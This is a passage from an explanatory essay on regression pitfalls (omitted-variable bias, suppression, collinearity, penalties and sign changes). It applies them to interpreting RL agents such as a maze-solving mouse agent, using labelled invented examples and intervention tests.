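If the analyst leaves out x₂, the first of the two equations above gives the coefficient on x₁ as b₁ + r₁₂b₂, which is 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40. This is the original coefficient on path distance plus a share of the straight-line coefficient, in proportion to how well path distance predicts straight-line distance.

The general formula works the same way for any number of features. Fit the full model, then drop some of its features. The new coefficient on a retained feature i is

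bᵢ + Σ bⱼdⱼᵢ,

where the sum runs over the dropped features, bⱼ is the coefficient of dropped feature j in the full model, and dⱼᵢ is the coefficient of feature i in a regression of feature j on all the retained features. The added sum is the omitted-variable bias. A dropped feature contributes nothing if its own coefficient was zero or if the retained feature has no part in predicting it. If the agent avoids coins near the top edge, for example, and coins near the top edge tend to be far away, a model without the coin's height will exaggerate the effect of distance.

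The word "bias" is accurate only if the full model is the right one. An economist estimating the effect of schooling on wages may have a causal theory to justify that assumption, but someone analyzing an agent usually has only a list of candidate features. O'Brien (2007) makes a related point in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*. When an analyst drops a feature to reduce collinearity, the remaining coefficients no longer control for it, so the analyst is testing a different model and often a different theory.

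Adding a feature can also make a coefficient hard to interpret. O'Brien imagines predicting students' grades from their scores on two achievement tests that measure the same thing. The coefficient on one test then describes the effect of achievement with achievement held fixed, a mistake known as the partialling fallacy. The six-feature maze model comes close to this because it includes two nearly identical straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner. Dropping one of them or combining them makes more sense than interpreting both coefficients.

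### Suppression and Simpson's paradox

A feature that is uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve a model. Suppose the coin game has grids of several sizes and allows more moves on the larger ones. The number of moves left has a correlation of 0.5 with the log-odds of going for the coin. The distance to the exit has a correlation of 0, but it has a correlation of 0.6 with the number of moves left, because larger grids have both. The two-feature formula gives

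b(exit distance) = (0 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ −0.47

b(moves left) = 0.5 / 0.64 ≈ 0.78.

The share of variance explained rises from 25% to 39%, an effect called suppression. Twenty moves are plenty if the exit is 5 steps away but barely enough if it is 18 steps away, so the exit distance corrects the number of moves for those the agent needs to get out. An analyst who screened features one at a time would have discarded the exit distance.

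In this invented case the coefficient from the larger model is easy to explain, and the correlation of zero is the misleading figure. The path distance in the earlier example also improves the model mainly by correcting another feature, but there the gain is tiny, from 25.0% to 25.9% of the variance. Suppression describes what a feature does for the prediction, and it is compatible with a real influence on the agent or with none. (The next section considers when a changed sign is meaningful.)

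Simpson's paradox is the same kind of reversal, where the added feature sorts cases into groups. Suppose some levels of the coin game have a generous time limit and others a tight one. The table shows the number of episodes in which the agent fetched the coin, again with invented figures.

| Time limit | Near coin | Far coin |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 320 of 400 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Tight | 20 of 100 (20%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
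| All levels | 340 of 500 (68%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

Overall, the agent fetches near coins more often than far ones, but among levels with the same time limit, it fetches far coins more often. This reversal happens because most far coins are in levels with a tight limit, where the agent rarely fetches any coin. In a logistic regression whose only feature is 1 for a far coin and 0 for a near one, the coefficient is −1.08. When the time limit is added as a feature, the far-coin coefficient becomes positive, between 0.54 and 0.81. The omitted-variable formula explains the change, since far coins predict a tight limit and a tight limit has a large negative coefficient.

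### How correlation makes estimates noisy

None of these examples involves chance, since the reversals would appear in an unlimited sample. To see where noise comes in, return to the detour calculation. Each coefficient depends only on the part of its feature that the other features cannot predict. If Rᵢ² is the share of the variance of feature i that a regression on the other features explains, the part left over has a sum of squares of (1 − Rᵢ²)Σxᵢ², where xᵢ is the feature measured from its mean. If the errors are independent and have variance σ², the sampling variance of the coefficient is

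Var(bᵢ) = σ² / [(1 − Rᵢ²)Σxᵢ²].

With uncorrelated features, Rᵢ² would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/Σxᵢ². The ratio of the two is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − Rᵢ²).

For two features, Rᵢ² equals r₁₂², so a correlation of 0.886 gives a VIF of 1/(1 − 0.785) = 4.65. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by a factor of about 2.2. The highest VIF in the maze study, 108, multiplies the standard error by 10.4. Less than 1% of such a feature's variance is independent of the other features, and its coefficient is estimated from that share alone.

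Increasing the sample size distinguishes noise from a change in what a coefficient means. In the earlier example, 100 states would give b₁ a standard error of 0.19 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.57, so the analyst could not tell whether the coefficient was positive. With 5,000 states, the interval would run from 0.15 to 0.25, but the sign would still be the opposite of the one b₁ has when path distance is the only feature. The surprising positive coefficient in the maze study was also positive in a second sample of mazes.

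When two features have a strong positive correlation, the data determine the sum of their coefficients much more precisely than the split between them. At a correlation of 0.886, the standard error of the difference b₁ − b₂ is about four times that of the sum. This explains why, in the regressions of Mini and colleagues, the coefficients on the two distances to the cheese kept the same sum in a much smaller sample while the split between them changed.

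### Why cut-offs are conventions

Mini and colleagues treated a VIF above 4 as a warning. O'Brien collects other rules from textbooks and software manuals, with thresholds of 5, 10 and even 30, and no calculation singles out any of them. The VIF depends only on the features, while the precision of a coefficient also depends on the number of cases, the spread of the feature and how well the model predicts the outcome. O'Brien's full formula is

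estimated Var(bᵢ) = VIF × (1 − R_y²) × Σy² / [(n − k − 1)Σxᵢ²],

where R_y² is the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains, y is the outcome measured from its mean, n is the number of cases and k the number of features. He compares three hypothetical analyses in which the coefficient and the spread of the variables are the same.

| VIF | Variance explained by the model | Cases | t-value |
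|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40% | 100 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 90% | 397 | 3.67 |
| 40 | 95% | 1,585 | 7.35 |

The analysis with the highest VIF has the most precise coefficient. O'Brien endorses a maxim from a standard book on the subject that "collinearity does not hurt so long as it does not bite". He also repeats the econometrician Arthur Goldberger's joke that textbooks devote many pages to multicollinearity and few to small samples because small samples lack an impressive name, for which Goldberger proposed "micronumerosity".

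Someone studying an agent can usually run it again, so sample size is the easiest of these quantities to change. Dividing the number of cases by a feature's VIF gives roughly the number of cases that would estimate its coefficient equally precisely if the features were uncorrelated. The 5,239 mazes are equivalent to about 1,130 for the coefficient on path distance in the three-feature model, and to about 49 for a feature with a VIF of 108. An analyst who controls the level generator can often make the features uncorrelated, which O'Brien observes is likely only in a designed experiment, something a social scientist can seldom arrange.

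Adding a correlated feature doesn't always make the other coefficients less precise. In the suppression example, the VIF is 1.56, but the added feature reduces the unexplained variance to 61% of the total. The product is 0.95, so the standard error of the exit-distance coefficient is slightly smaller than when exit distance was the only feature. *On the minimum strength of (unobserved) covariates to overturn an insignificant result* (2024) separates the effects on the estimate and the standard error in linear regression. To double a t-value, an added feature has to double the estimate's distance from the hypothesised value, halve the standard error, or do some of each. In the suppression example with 100 cases, the t-value for exit distance goes from 0 to −4.7, entirely because the estimate changes. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Lenz and Sahn of published articles whose results depended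 on such additions. None of the articles justified the choice or disclosed the reversal.

A low VIF is less reassuring than it seems. *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?* (2025) argues that a VIF below some threshold gives no valid logical basis for ruling out false positives caused by collinearity. *Additional caution regarding rules of thumb for variance inflation factors* (2025) extends O'Brien's analysis to misspecified models and finds further reason for caution.

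Suppose an agent responds only to path distance, and true path distance has a correlation of −0.5 with the outcome and 0.886 with straight-line distance. Random errors in the analyst's code account for 10% of the variance in the recorded path distances. The recorded path distance then gets a coefficient of −0.35, and straight-line distance gets −0.15 although the agent ignores it. The VIF is only 3.4. With 5,000 cases, the false coefficient has a t-value of −6.6, and a larger sample would make it look even more convincing. Path distances in a maze are easy to compute without error, but fitting a straight line to a curved response can cause a similar problem.

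### When dropping a feature cannot reverse a sign

An analyst can sometimes rule out a sign change without refitting the model. Dropping one feature from a linear regression cannot change the sign of a retained coefficient whose t-value is larger in absolute value than the dropped feature's, according to a theorem Leamer restates from his 1975 article, *A result on the sign of restricted least-squares estimates*.

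The proof is short. Let tᵢ and tⱼ be the t-values of the retained and the dropped feature in the full model, and let c be the correlation between their two estimated coefficients. Dropping feature j changes the retained coefficient from bᵢ to a new value bᵢ*, and

bᵢ* / SE(bᵢ) = tᵢ − c·tⱼ,

where SE(bᵢ) is the standard error in the full model. Since c lies between −1 and 1, the term c·tⱼ cannot outweigh tᵢ if tᵢ is the larger of the two.

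In the earlier example with 100 states, the path distance has a t-value of 1.1 and the straight-line distance has a t-value of −3.6. Dropping the path distance therefore cannot reverse the sign of the straight-line coefficient, which moves from −0.68 to −0.50. Dropping the straight-line distance could reverse the sign of the path coefficient, and it does. A larger absolute t-value on the dropped feature makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee it, because c·tⱼ must also have the same sign as tᵢ and be larger in absolute value.

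In *Coefficient Sign Changes When Restricting Regression Models Under Instrumental Variables Estimation*, Giles (1989) stresses that the result is algebraic and requires no statistical assumptions. The result does not show whether either sign is right. He also lists extensions by other economists, including one to cases where the analyst restricts combinations of coefficients instead of deleting a single feature.

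The theorem covers dropping one feature at a time. When the data contain near-duplicate features, dropping them one at a time can miss a sign change. This contradicts Leamer's conjecture that the full regression, together with those that leave out one feature each, would reveal every sign a coefficient can take across all possible subsets. If the example had a third feature almost identical to the straight-line distance, dropping either copy would let the other take its place, and the path coefficient would stay near +0.20. Dropping both would lower it to −0.40. Fitting many different subsets of the features, as Grietzer and Turner did for the maze agent, can catch such a reversal.

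The theorem is only a guide for logistic regression, because refitting the model changes how much weight each case gets. A strong L1 penalty moves the fit further from the theorem's conditions. Mini and colleagues report their coefficients without standard errors, so readers cannot apply the test to the maze models even roughly.

### What is different in logistic regression

Adding a feature that is uncorrelated with the others leaves their coefficients unchanged in linear regression, but generally increases their magnitude in logistic regression. Mood (2010) explained this in *Logistic Regression* to fellow sociologists, many of whom had been comparing coefficients across models as if the linear rule applied.

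Suppose the exit lies beyond the coin in half of all episodes, regardless of how far away the coin is. In those episodes, the log-odds that the agent fetches the coin are 3 for a near coin and 2 for a far one, which correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.88. In the other episodes, the log-odds are −1 and −2, and the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.12. A near coin therefore raises the log-odds by 1 in both groups. An analyst who doesn't record the exit's position sees only the average probabilities, which are 0.61 for near coins and 0.50 for far ones. The log-odds of those averages are 0.45 and 0, so her coefficient for a near coin is 0.45 instead of 1.

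Both coefficients are correct, but 1 applies to episodes with a known exit position and 0.45 to the whole mixture. Statisticians call log-odds non-collapsible because the effect in the mixture is not an average of the effects in the groups. Differences in probability do average out, so a near coin that raises the probability by 7 points in the first group and 15 in the second raises it by 11 points overall.

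Mood describes the mechanism through a hidden score that produces one outcome when it is above zero and the other when it is below. The score is a weighted sum of the features plus random variation, and logistic regression fixes the variance of the random part at 3.29. If the analyst omits a feature x₂ that matters, its effect joins the random part, whose variance really increases. The model can't represent the increase, so it shrinks the remaining coefficients instead. The coefficient on x₁ becomes approximately

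(β₁ + β₂g) × √[3.29 / (3.29 + β₂²v)],

where β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients in the full model, g is the slope in a regression of x₂ on x₁, and v is the variance of x₂ that x₁ leaves unexplained. The first factor is the omitted-variable formula again, and the second is the shrinkage, which remains even if g is zero.

In Mood's example with artificial data, the coefficient of IQ in a model of university entry rises from 0.80 to 0.99 when she adds the student's sex, although sex and IQ are uncorrelated. She also ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 cases each, with two uncorrelated features and a true β₁ of 1. When she left out the other feature, the average estimate of β₁ was 0.95 when β₂ was 0.5, 0.84 when it was 1, and 0.61 when it was 2. The formula gives slightly less shrinkage (0.97, 0.88 and 0.67) because the combined random part no longer has the shape that logistic regression assumes.

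This shrinkage affects all the coefficients in a model in the same proportion, so it cannot reverse a sign or change their relative sizes. If the features have a standard deviation of 1, as the intercept suggests, adding a feature with a coefficient of 1.099 should enlarge the others by about a fifth at most. But the coefficient on path distance more than doubled, while the one on straight-line distance hardly moved, from −0.516 to −0.515. Most of the change in the maze coefficients must therefore come from correlations between the features.

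Non-collapsibility is a greater problem when comparing agents. Mood warns against comparing logistic coefficients across groups because the amount of unexplained variation may differ. This also applies to the 13 networks trained with different cheese regions. If one network behaves more erratically than another, all its coefficients will be smaller, even if the three distances have the same relative importance in both. The ratio of two coefficients from the same network is safer to compare across networks, although collinearity still makes it unstable.

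Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, replied to Mood with a talk subtitled "Why we often can do what we think we can do". Mood (2017), in *Logistic regression*, reports that researchers have widely changed how they present such results since her first article. When the target is a single action, an analyst can avoid the problem by fitting a linear regression to the log-odds the network gives that action, as in the two-feature example.

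### What penalties do with near-duplicates

Analysts often respond to collinearity by penalising large coefficients. The L1 penalty uses the sum of their absolute values, ridge regression uses the sum of their squares, and the elastic net uses both.

Suppose two features are exact duplicates and their coefficients should sum to −2.24. The L1 penalty is the same for every split in which neither coefficient is positive, such as −2.24 and 0 or −1.12 and −1.12, so which one the fitting software returns is arbitrary. Ridge regression and the elastic net give duplicates equal coefficients because their penalties include the squares of the coefficients, and the sum of squares is smallest when the split is even. Here, 1.12² + 1.12² is half of 2.24² + 0².

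When two features are near-duplicates, the L1 penalty tends to keep the one that predicts slightly better and set the other's coefficient to zero. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.99, and their correlations with the outcome are −0.500 and −0.495. Any L1 penalty, however small, gives the second feature a coefficient of exactly zero. If the two outcome correlations were swapped in the next sample, the first feature's coefficient would be zero instead. A zero coefficient in such a model is therefore poor evidence that the agent ignores the feature.

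The next table shows the results of applying each method to the earlier example, where the features have correlations of −0.40 and −0.50 with the outcome. Each fit minimises half the mean squared error plus λΣ|b| + (k/2)Σb².

| Method | Path distance | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone, no penalty | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Both features, no penalty | +0.20 | −0.68 |
| L1, λ = 0.05 | 0 | −0.45 |
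| Ridge, k = 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.27 |
| Elastic net, λ = 0.05 and k = 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.25 |

The same three correlations give the path distance a positive, zero or negative coefficient, depending on the penalty. Ridge regression restores the negative sign here once k exceeds about 0.11, but only by pulling the two coefficients towards each other. The relationship that made the unpenalised coefficient positive is still in the data. O'Brien describes ridge regression as trading bias for lower variance, and cites a result that, under the assumptions of the linear model, the unpenalised confidence intervals are already the narrowest possible for their level of confidence. A penalty can improve predictions on new cases, but it adds no information about which of two correlated features the agent uses.

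The six-feature maze model shows that a weak penalty may not even remove opposite signs. Its coefficients on the two straight-line distances to the corner were −2.522 and +0.282, whose absolute values add up to 2.804. Assigning their sum, −2.240, to one feature would have reduced that total to 2.240. The fit kept the opposite signs because the small improvement in prediction outweighed the increase in the penalty.

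## Does a changed sign mean that the coefficient is an artefact?

A changed sign shows that a feature's relation to the agent's behaviour depends on which other features the model holds fixed, not that the coefficient is an artefact. In the maze study, this dependence has a simple arithmetical explanation. Grietzer and Turner nevertheless used sign changes to decide which features to trust, and wrote that the decision square's distance to the corner "falls away as a statistical artifact". Their rule is reasonable for choosing which findings to report without qualification, but it is a poor test of whether a finding is spurious.

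### The rule and the case for it

A feature passes if a model using only that feature beats the base rate, and if the feature's coefficient keeps the same sign when correlated features are added. A statistician had suggested watching for sign changes, and Grietzer and Turner acknowledge that the procedure isn't rigorous.

The best argument for the rule is that it limits explanations made up to fit the results. Eleven overlapping distances allow 2,047 different models, so an analyst who wants to explain a surprising sign will usually find a way. A feature that passes is also easier to describe, because its effect can be stated without listing the other features in the model. For example, one can say that the mouse gets the cheese less often when the path to it is longer. The three features that passed matched the group's impressions from the videos, and editing mazes by hand gave further support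 for two of them. The rejected features had no such support, their gains did not add up, and the group could not think of a mechanism for them.

### A sum that links the path distances

Because the path from the cheese to the corner square always runs through the decision square, its length is a sum:

steps(cheese, corner) = steps(cheese, decision square) + steps(decision square, corner).

Suppose a model already contains the steps from the decision square to the cheese, and an analyst adds the steps from the cheese to the corner. With the first distance held fixed, the second can grow only if the decision square is farther from the corner. If b and c are the two coefficients per step, then

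b·steps(cheese, decision square) + c·steps(cheese, corner)

= (b + c)·steps(cheese, decision square) + c·steps(decision square, corner).

The coefficient c is therefore what the decision square's own distance to the corner would get if it replaced the added feature. In the four-feature model of April 2023, the added coefficient was +1.099, so a farther corner makes the mouse more likely to reach the cheese, given the model's other three distances. The group found the same surprising result in March, when it measured the decision square's distance to the corner in a straight line.

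This argument is an inference from Mini and colleagues' description of the mazes and their published coefficients, and they do not make it themselves. The conclusion about the sign doesn't depend on how they scaled the features, because rescaling a feature changes the size of its coefficient but not its sign. The L1 penalty depends on the sizes of the coefficients, so the models fitted with and without rescaling would differ slightly, but a weak penalty would keep them close.

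The sum also shows that a changed sign can mean little. Suppose, with invented figures, that the number of steps to the cheese has a standard deviation of 6 and the number from the cheese to the corner has a standard deviation of 10. If the published coefficients refer to standardised features, they become −0.20 and +0.11 per step. Any two of the three path distances determine the third, so there are three ways to write the same model.

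| Path distances in the model | Cheese to decision square | Cheese to corner | Decision square to corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two | −0.20 | +0.11 | – |
| First and third | −0.09 | – | +0.11 |
| Last two | – | −0.09 | +0.20 |

All three rows give the same prediction for every maze. The coefficient on the path distance from the cheese to the corner is positive in the first row and negative in the last, so its sign depends on which of that distance's two parts the analyst also included. The coefficient on the decision square's distance to the corner is positive in both rows where it appears.

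### How well this explains the other numbers

The sum explains why the coefficient on the path distance from the cheese to the corner fell almost to zero when the group added a fifth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region. The model already included the steps to the cheese, so the path distance from the cheese to the corner added only the decision square's distance to the corner, and the new feature measures nearly the same thing.

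For the same reason, the gains do not add up. Grietzer and Turner found that almost any fourth feature brought a large gain, but a fifth then added little. Six of the eight features outside their main model contain the same information, the decision square's distance to the corner, which a model needs only once. Four measure this distance directly. The other two, the path distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the corner region, contain it through the sum, although the sum holds only roughly for the region.

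The sum also helps explain why the coefficient on the path distance to the cheese more than doubled, from −0.577 to −1.211, when the fourth feature was added. If the cheese is one step farther from the decision square but the path from cheese to corner stays the same length, the decision square must be one step nearer the corner. The new coefficient combines both changes, and both make the agent less likely to go to the cheese. With the invented standard deviations above, the part due to the distance to the cheese alone is −1.211 + 0.6 × 1.099, or about −0.55, which is close to the original value.

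The coefficient on the path distance to the cheese fits this explanation less well. It should have returned to around −0.6 or −0.7 once the fifth feature had taken over the information about the corner, but it returned only to −0.911. The straight-line and path versions of the corner distance differ, and the coefficient on the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner also changed, so some further correlation among the features must be involved.

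### Is there a mechanism?

Mini and colleagues expected a negative sign because of the mouse's training, but one reader of their March post expected a positive one. A longer path to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go there, he or she argued, and a longer path to the corner should make it less likely to go to the corner, which leaves the cheese. This explanation is at least as natural as the group's. The regression predicts a choice between two destinations, and anything that makes one less attractive should favour the other. (A later section shows that an agent that discounts future rewards would behave this way.)

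The absence of an intuitive mechanism was therefore weak evidence that the coefficient was an artefact, since it depended on which mechanisms the group had considered. But a plausible mechanism doesn't establish that the mouse responds to the corner's distance, because several other explanations would also account for the sign.

A second reader suggested that the feature might compensate for curved relationships that a weighted sum cannot represent. The group's plots support the idea that such relationships exist, since the mouse's success rate fell unevenly as the cheese got farther from the corner. A straight line fits this pattern badly, and a correlated feature can get a coefficient because it corrects the error.

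Maze size could also be responsible. A decision square can be far from the corner only in a large maze, and the mouse may behave differently in large mazes for reasons unrelated to that distance. Even if the distance had no effect on the first turn, the choice of outcome variable would make the coefficient positive, because a mouse that takes a long path towards the corner has more steps in which to turn back by chance and find the cheese.

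An analyst could separate some of these explanations by refitting the regression with different variables. She could replace the cheese-to-corner path distance with the number of steps from the decision square to the corner, add a term for maze size, and allow the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner to have a nonlinear effect. She could also predict the probability of the first step towards the cheese instead of the final outcome. If the coefficient stayed clearly positive, chance reversals, maze size and that nonlinear effect would be poor explanations. Mini and colleagues published their data, so most of this would take little work.

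### What the stability checks can establish

The paper's phrase "sign flip" can mean that a coefficient's sign changes from one training split to another, which indicates noise. It can also mean that a feature's coefficient has a different sign in a large model than it has when the feature is used alone, and this doesn't indicate noise.

Grietzer and Turner repeated the six-feature regression dozens of times and rejected some features because they "always go near zero or sign-flip". That is a fair reason to reject a feature whose coefficient is near zero, but a coefficient that is clearly positive every time is evidence that the positive association is real. If noise had produced the sign, about half of all fresh samples would have given the opposite one. Because the splits overlapped, their agreement is only weak evidence, but the same pattern of changed signs appeared in the second batch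 of mazes.

The published figures allow a rough check. If the features are standardised and the penalty is weak, a coefficient's standard error is roughly proportional to the square root of its variance inflation factor (VIF). The table shows three coefficients from the six-feature model, each divided by that square root, and estimates of how many standard errors each coefficient is from zero, given 5,239 mazes and a model of this accuracy.

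| Feature | Coefficient | VIF | Coefficient / √VIF | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, path | +1.142 | 7.88 | 0.41 | about 10 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.523 | 5.16 | −0.23 | about 5 |
| Cheese to corner region, straight line | +0.282 | 107.52 | 0.03 | less than 1 |

The group kept the second feature and rejected the other two. Rejecting the third was justified, because its positive sign could easily be noise. The first feature's sign also changed, but the data support its coefficient more strongly than the second feature's.

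If a coefficient keeps its sign across the 200 random subsets of features, its direction does not depend on which other features from the list are in the model, though a longer list might still reverse it. The group also applied the test with some tolerance. In the April post, the coefficient for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign in a few subsets. Applying the rule strictly would have removed this feature, even though removing it lowers the three-feature model's accuracy more than removing either of the other two.

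### What screening one feature at a time discards

The rule also requires a feature to predict well alone. This requirement would have excluded the exit distance in the coin game, even though adding that feature improved the model. The exit distance had no correlation with the outcome. The decision square's distance to the corner may be a similar case. Adding the fourth and fifth features to the maze model nearly doubled the coefficient on the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, much as adding the exit distance to the coin-game model increased the coefficient on the moves left.

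Judging features by accuracy makes the screen even stricter, because a feature that lowers the chance of success without bringing it below one half doesn't change any prediction. In the maze study, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner square scored 0.2 percentage points below the base rate, a difference of about two mazes in a test set of 1,050.

Leaving out one feature at a time, as Grietzer did in March, is better at keeping features that work only in combination, but it can make all three linked path distances look unnecessary.

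### Stable coefficients on features that carry no signal

A feature can also have a large, stable coefficient although it is unrelated to what the agent does. Suppose the coin game draws its grid in the middle of a larger screen, with a margin whose width varies from level to level. The agent responds to the coin's column within the grid. The analyst doesn't record that. She records the coin's column on the screen, which is the margin plus the column in the grid, and she records the margin separately. If each extra column in the grid lowers the log-odds of fetching the coin by 1, the best model is

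z = −1·(screen column) + 1·(margin),

because the difference between the two features is the column in the grid. The margin gets a coefficient as large as the other one. Every split of the data and every new batch of levels will give it the same sign, and dropping it makes the predictions much worse. But the margin is unrelated to the agent's choices, and if a programmer widened it and moved the whole picture along, the agent would do exactly the same thing.

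Haufe and colleagues (2014) warned brain researchers about this in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. A sensor that records only background noise can get a large weight, because subtracting its reading removes noise from another sensor's reading. They recommended converting the weights into a pattern that shows how strongly each feature varies with the model's output. In the coin game, the screen column varies with the output and the margin does not, so the margin's value in the pattern is zero. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) showed in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that most of the popular explanation methods they analysed also assign some importance to such a feature.

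The maze group's requirement that a feature predict well alone would guard against artefacts here by excluding the margin, but it also excluded the decision square's distance to the corner, which the mouse may well respond to. On its own, each feature has almost no relation to the outcome, but it has a clear coefficient in a larger model. A rule that uses only the regression output therefore cannot accept one and reject the other. An experimenter could tell them apart by widening the margin in one game and lengthening the path to the corner in the other.

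A feature can also pass both halves of the rule without influencing the mouse. If the mouse responded to an unmeasured property that grows with distance, such as the number of junctions on the way to the cheese, the path and straight-line distances might each predict well alone and keep their negative signs in every subset, even though the mouse used neither.

### Sets of equally accurate models

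There are usually many models that predict almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) summarises his point that each of these models can give a different picture of which variables are important.

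Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting a feature's importance across the whole set of good models. The analyst chooses how much worse than the best model a good model may be. For each good model, she measures how much the error grows when she shuffles the feature's values among the cases, which breaks its connection with the outcome. She then reports the smallest and largest increases. If even the smallest is substantial, every good model of that type needs the feature. If the smallest is zero, at least one good model doesn't need it.

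For linear regression with standardised features, the corresponding range of a coefficient is easy to calculate. Among all models whose mean squared error is within ε of the best, coefficient i runs from

bᵢ − √(ε × VIFᵢ) to bᵢ + √(ε × VIFᵢ).

In the coin-game example from the previous section, path distance had a coefficient of +0.20 and straight-line distance had one of −0.68, both with a VIF of 4.65. If we count a model as good when it explains at most one percentage point less of the variance than the best model (ε = 0.01), the path coefficient ranges from −0.02 to 0.42 and the straight-line coefficient from −0.89 to −0.46. The straight-line coefficient is therefore clearly negative in every good model, while the path coefficient is zero in some.

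Unlike a confidence interval, this range does not shrink as the sample grows. More data would help identify the best model more precisely, but the others would still be nearly as good. Choosing ε means judging how large a loss of accuracy is still unimportant.

Laberge and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, recommend keeping only the statements about importance that are true in all the good models. The maze group's rule similarly keeps the signs that hold from model to model, but it doesn't restrict the comparison to good models. The path distance from the cheese to the corner had its negative sign in a single-feature model that was right in 73.2% of mazes. In the published April models that include this feature and are right in at least 84% of mazes, its coefficient is never negative. The decision square's straight-line distance to the corner region has a positive coefficient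 in both of the published multi-feature models that contain it. Both features therefore change sign only when the accurate published models are compared with much less accurate ones.

The group published only a handful of accurate models, so others might not agree. As the table of equivalent models above shows, a model that uses the number of steps from the cheese to the corner and from the decision square to the corner could be just as accurate and give the cheese's distance a negative coefficient. The positive association with the decision square's distance would remain, which is the finding worth reporting.

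### Policies that behave identically

Agents can differ in the same way as models of them. Gross and colleagues studied a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. They computed an optimal policy for completing five jobs and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, all on the same data but with different random starting weights. They then used a program called COOL-MC to find every state each network could reach and the probability of every transition, so the comparison did not depend on a sample of episodes. Eighty-two of the networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

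For each of the 82 networks, they ranked ten features by how strongly a small change in the feature affected the network's output. Only 21 networks shared their ranking with at least one other, and these 21 had nine different rankings between them. The nine rankings are similar. In all of them, the same feature comes first, the taxi's fuel and its two coordinates take places two to four, and the feature for having a passenger on board comes fifth. They differ only in the order within places two to four and within the last five, so a report limited to the points of agreement could still be quite informative about these networks.

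The top-ranked feature is a marker called "done". If it shows that the episode has ended, as its name suggests, its value never changes while the taxi still has decisions to make. It then could not affect the taxi's route, however sensitive the network would be to a change in it. This is a reason to be careful with such rankings, even where they match across all the networks.

Gross and colleagues then took five of the 82 networks, each with a different ranking, and required them to complete more jobs. The table gives each network's probability of completing all the jobs.

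| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 |

A surrogate fitted to the five-job task would have the same coefficients for all five networks, apart from sampling noise, because the networks behave the same way on that task. It could not show that network 2 can complete seven jobs and network 1 cannot. Refitting it with other features or checking its signs would not help, since the missing information is in situations that the five-job task never produces.

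The experiment does not show that the different rankings caused the different results. Gross and colleagues did not report whether networks with the same ranking also diverge when the task gets longer, and they left the link between feature importance and particular task changes to future work.

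## How can one test whether the agent really responds to a feature?

To test whether an agent responds to a feature, an analyst changes only that feature and compares the agent's behaviour before and after. For the maze agent, such tests give good evidence that the length of the path to the cheese affects its behaviour, but they do not establish whether the straight-line distance does too.

Psychologists can rarely run this test cleanly on a person. A clinician who sees the same file twice with one score altered may remember it, guess what the study is about, or be more tired the second time. A network with frozen weights doesn't have these problems. The maze agent also has no memory of earlier steps, so an analyst can put the mouse on any square, read the action probabilities, move one wall and read them again. The analyst gets both responses for every maze, whereas an experimenter who studies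 people often gets only one response from each person and has to compare groups.

### Association and intervention

Suppose the analyst of the coin game has a log of thousands of random levels, and y is the agent's log-odds of stepping towards the coin. She can compare the levels where the path to the coin happened to be 20 steps long with those where it was 14:

E[y | path = 20] − E[y | path = 14].

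This difference is an association. The levels with long paths are probably also larger, with more junctions and a more distant exit, and any of these could affect the agent. The effect of an intervention is

E[y | do(path = 20)] − E[y | do(path = 14)],

where "do" means that she sets the path length herself instead of waiting for it to occur.

A regression estimates the second quantity from the first by holding other features fixed. The estimate is reliable only if the model has the right form and includes every property that both affects the agent and varies with path length. It can be badly wrong, as in the previous section, where the screen margin had a large coefficient but no effect on the agent.

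### The hand-edited mazes

Grietzer and Turner edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese. They did not move the cheese, the decision square or the corner, so the straight-line distances between them stayed the same. They report that the edit reliably made the agent less likely to move towards the cheese. Mini and colleagues show one such pair of mazes, and describe the agent as far less likely to pursue the cheese in the maze with the longer path.

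This is the best evidence that the agent responds to path distance, because maze size and the position of the cheese cannot explain why the agent behaves differently in two mazes that share both. But neither account reports how many mazes the group edited, how much longer the paths became or how far the probability fell. Grietzer and Turner call their experience with these edits extensive but non-rigorous. A person who edits mazes by hand may also keep trying until the agent turns away, and readers can't tell from a single printed pair how often that happened.

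Editing the walls also changes more than the path length. The longer route may have more turns, more dead ends or a different first corridor, and a network that receives the maze as an image could respond to any of these. Lengthening the path by the same amount in several ways would help, since the turns and dead ends would vary.

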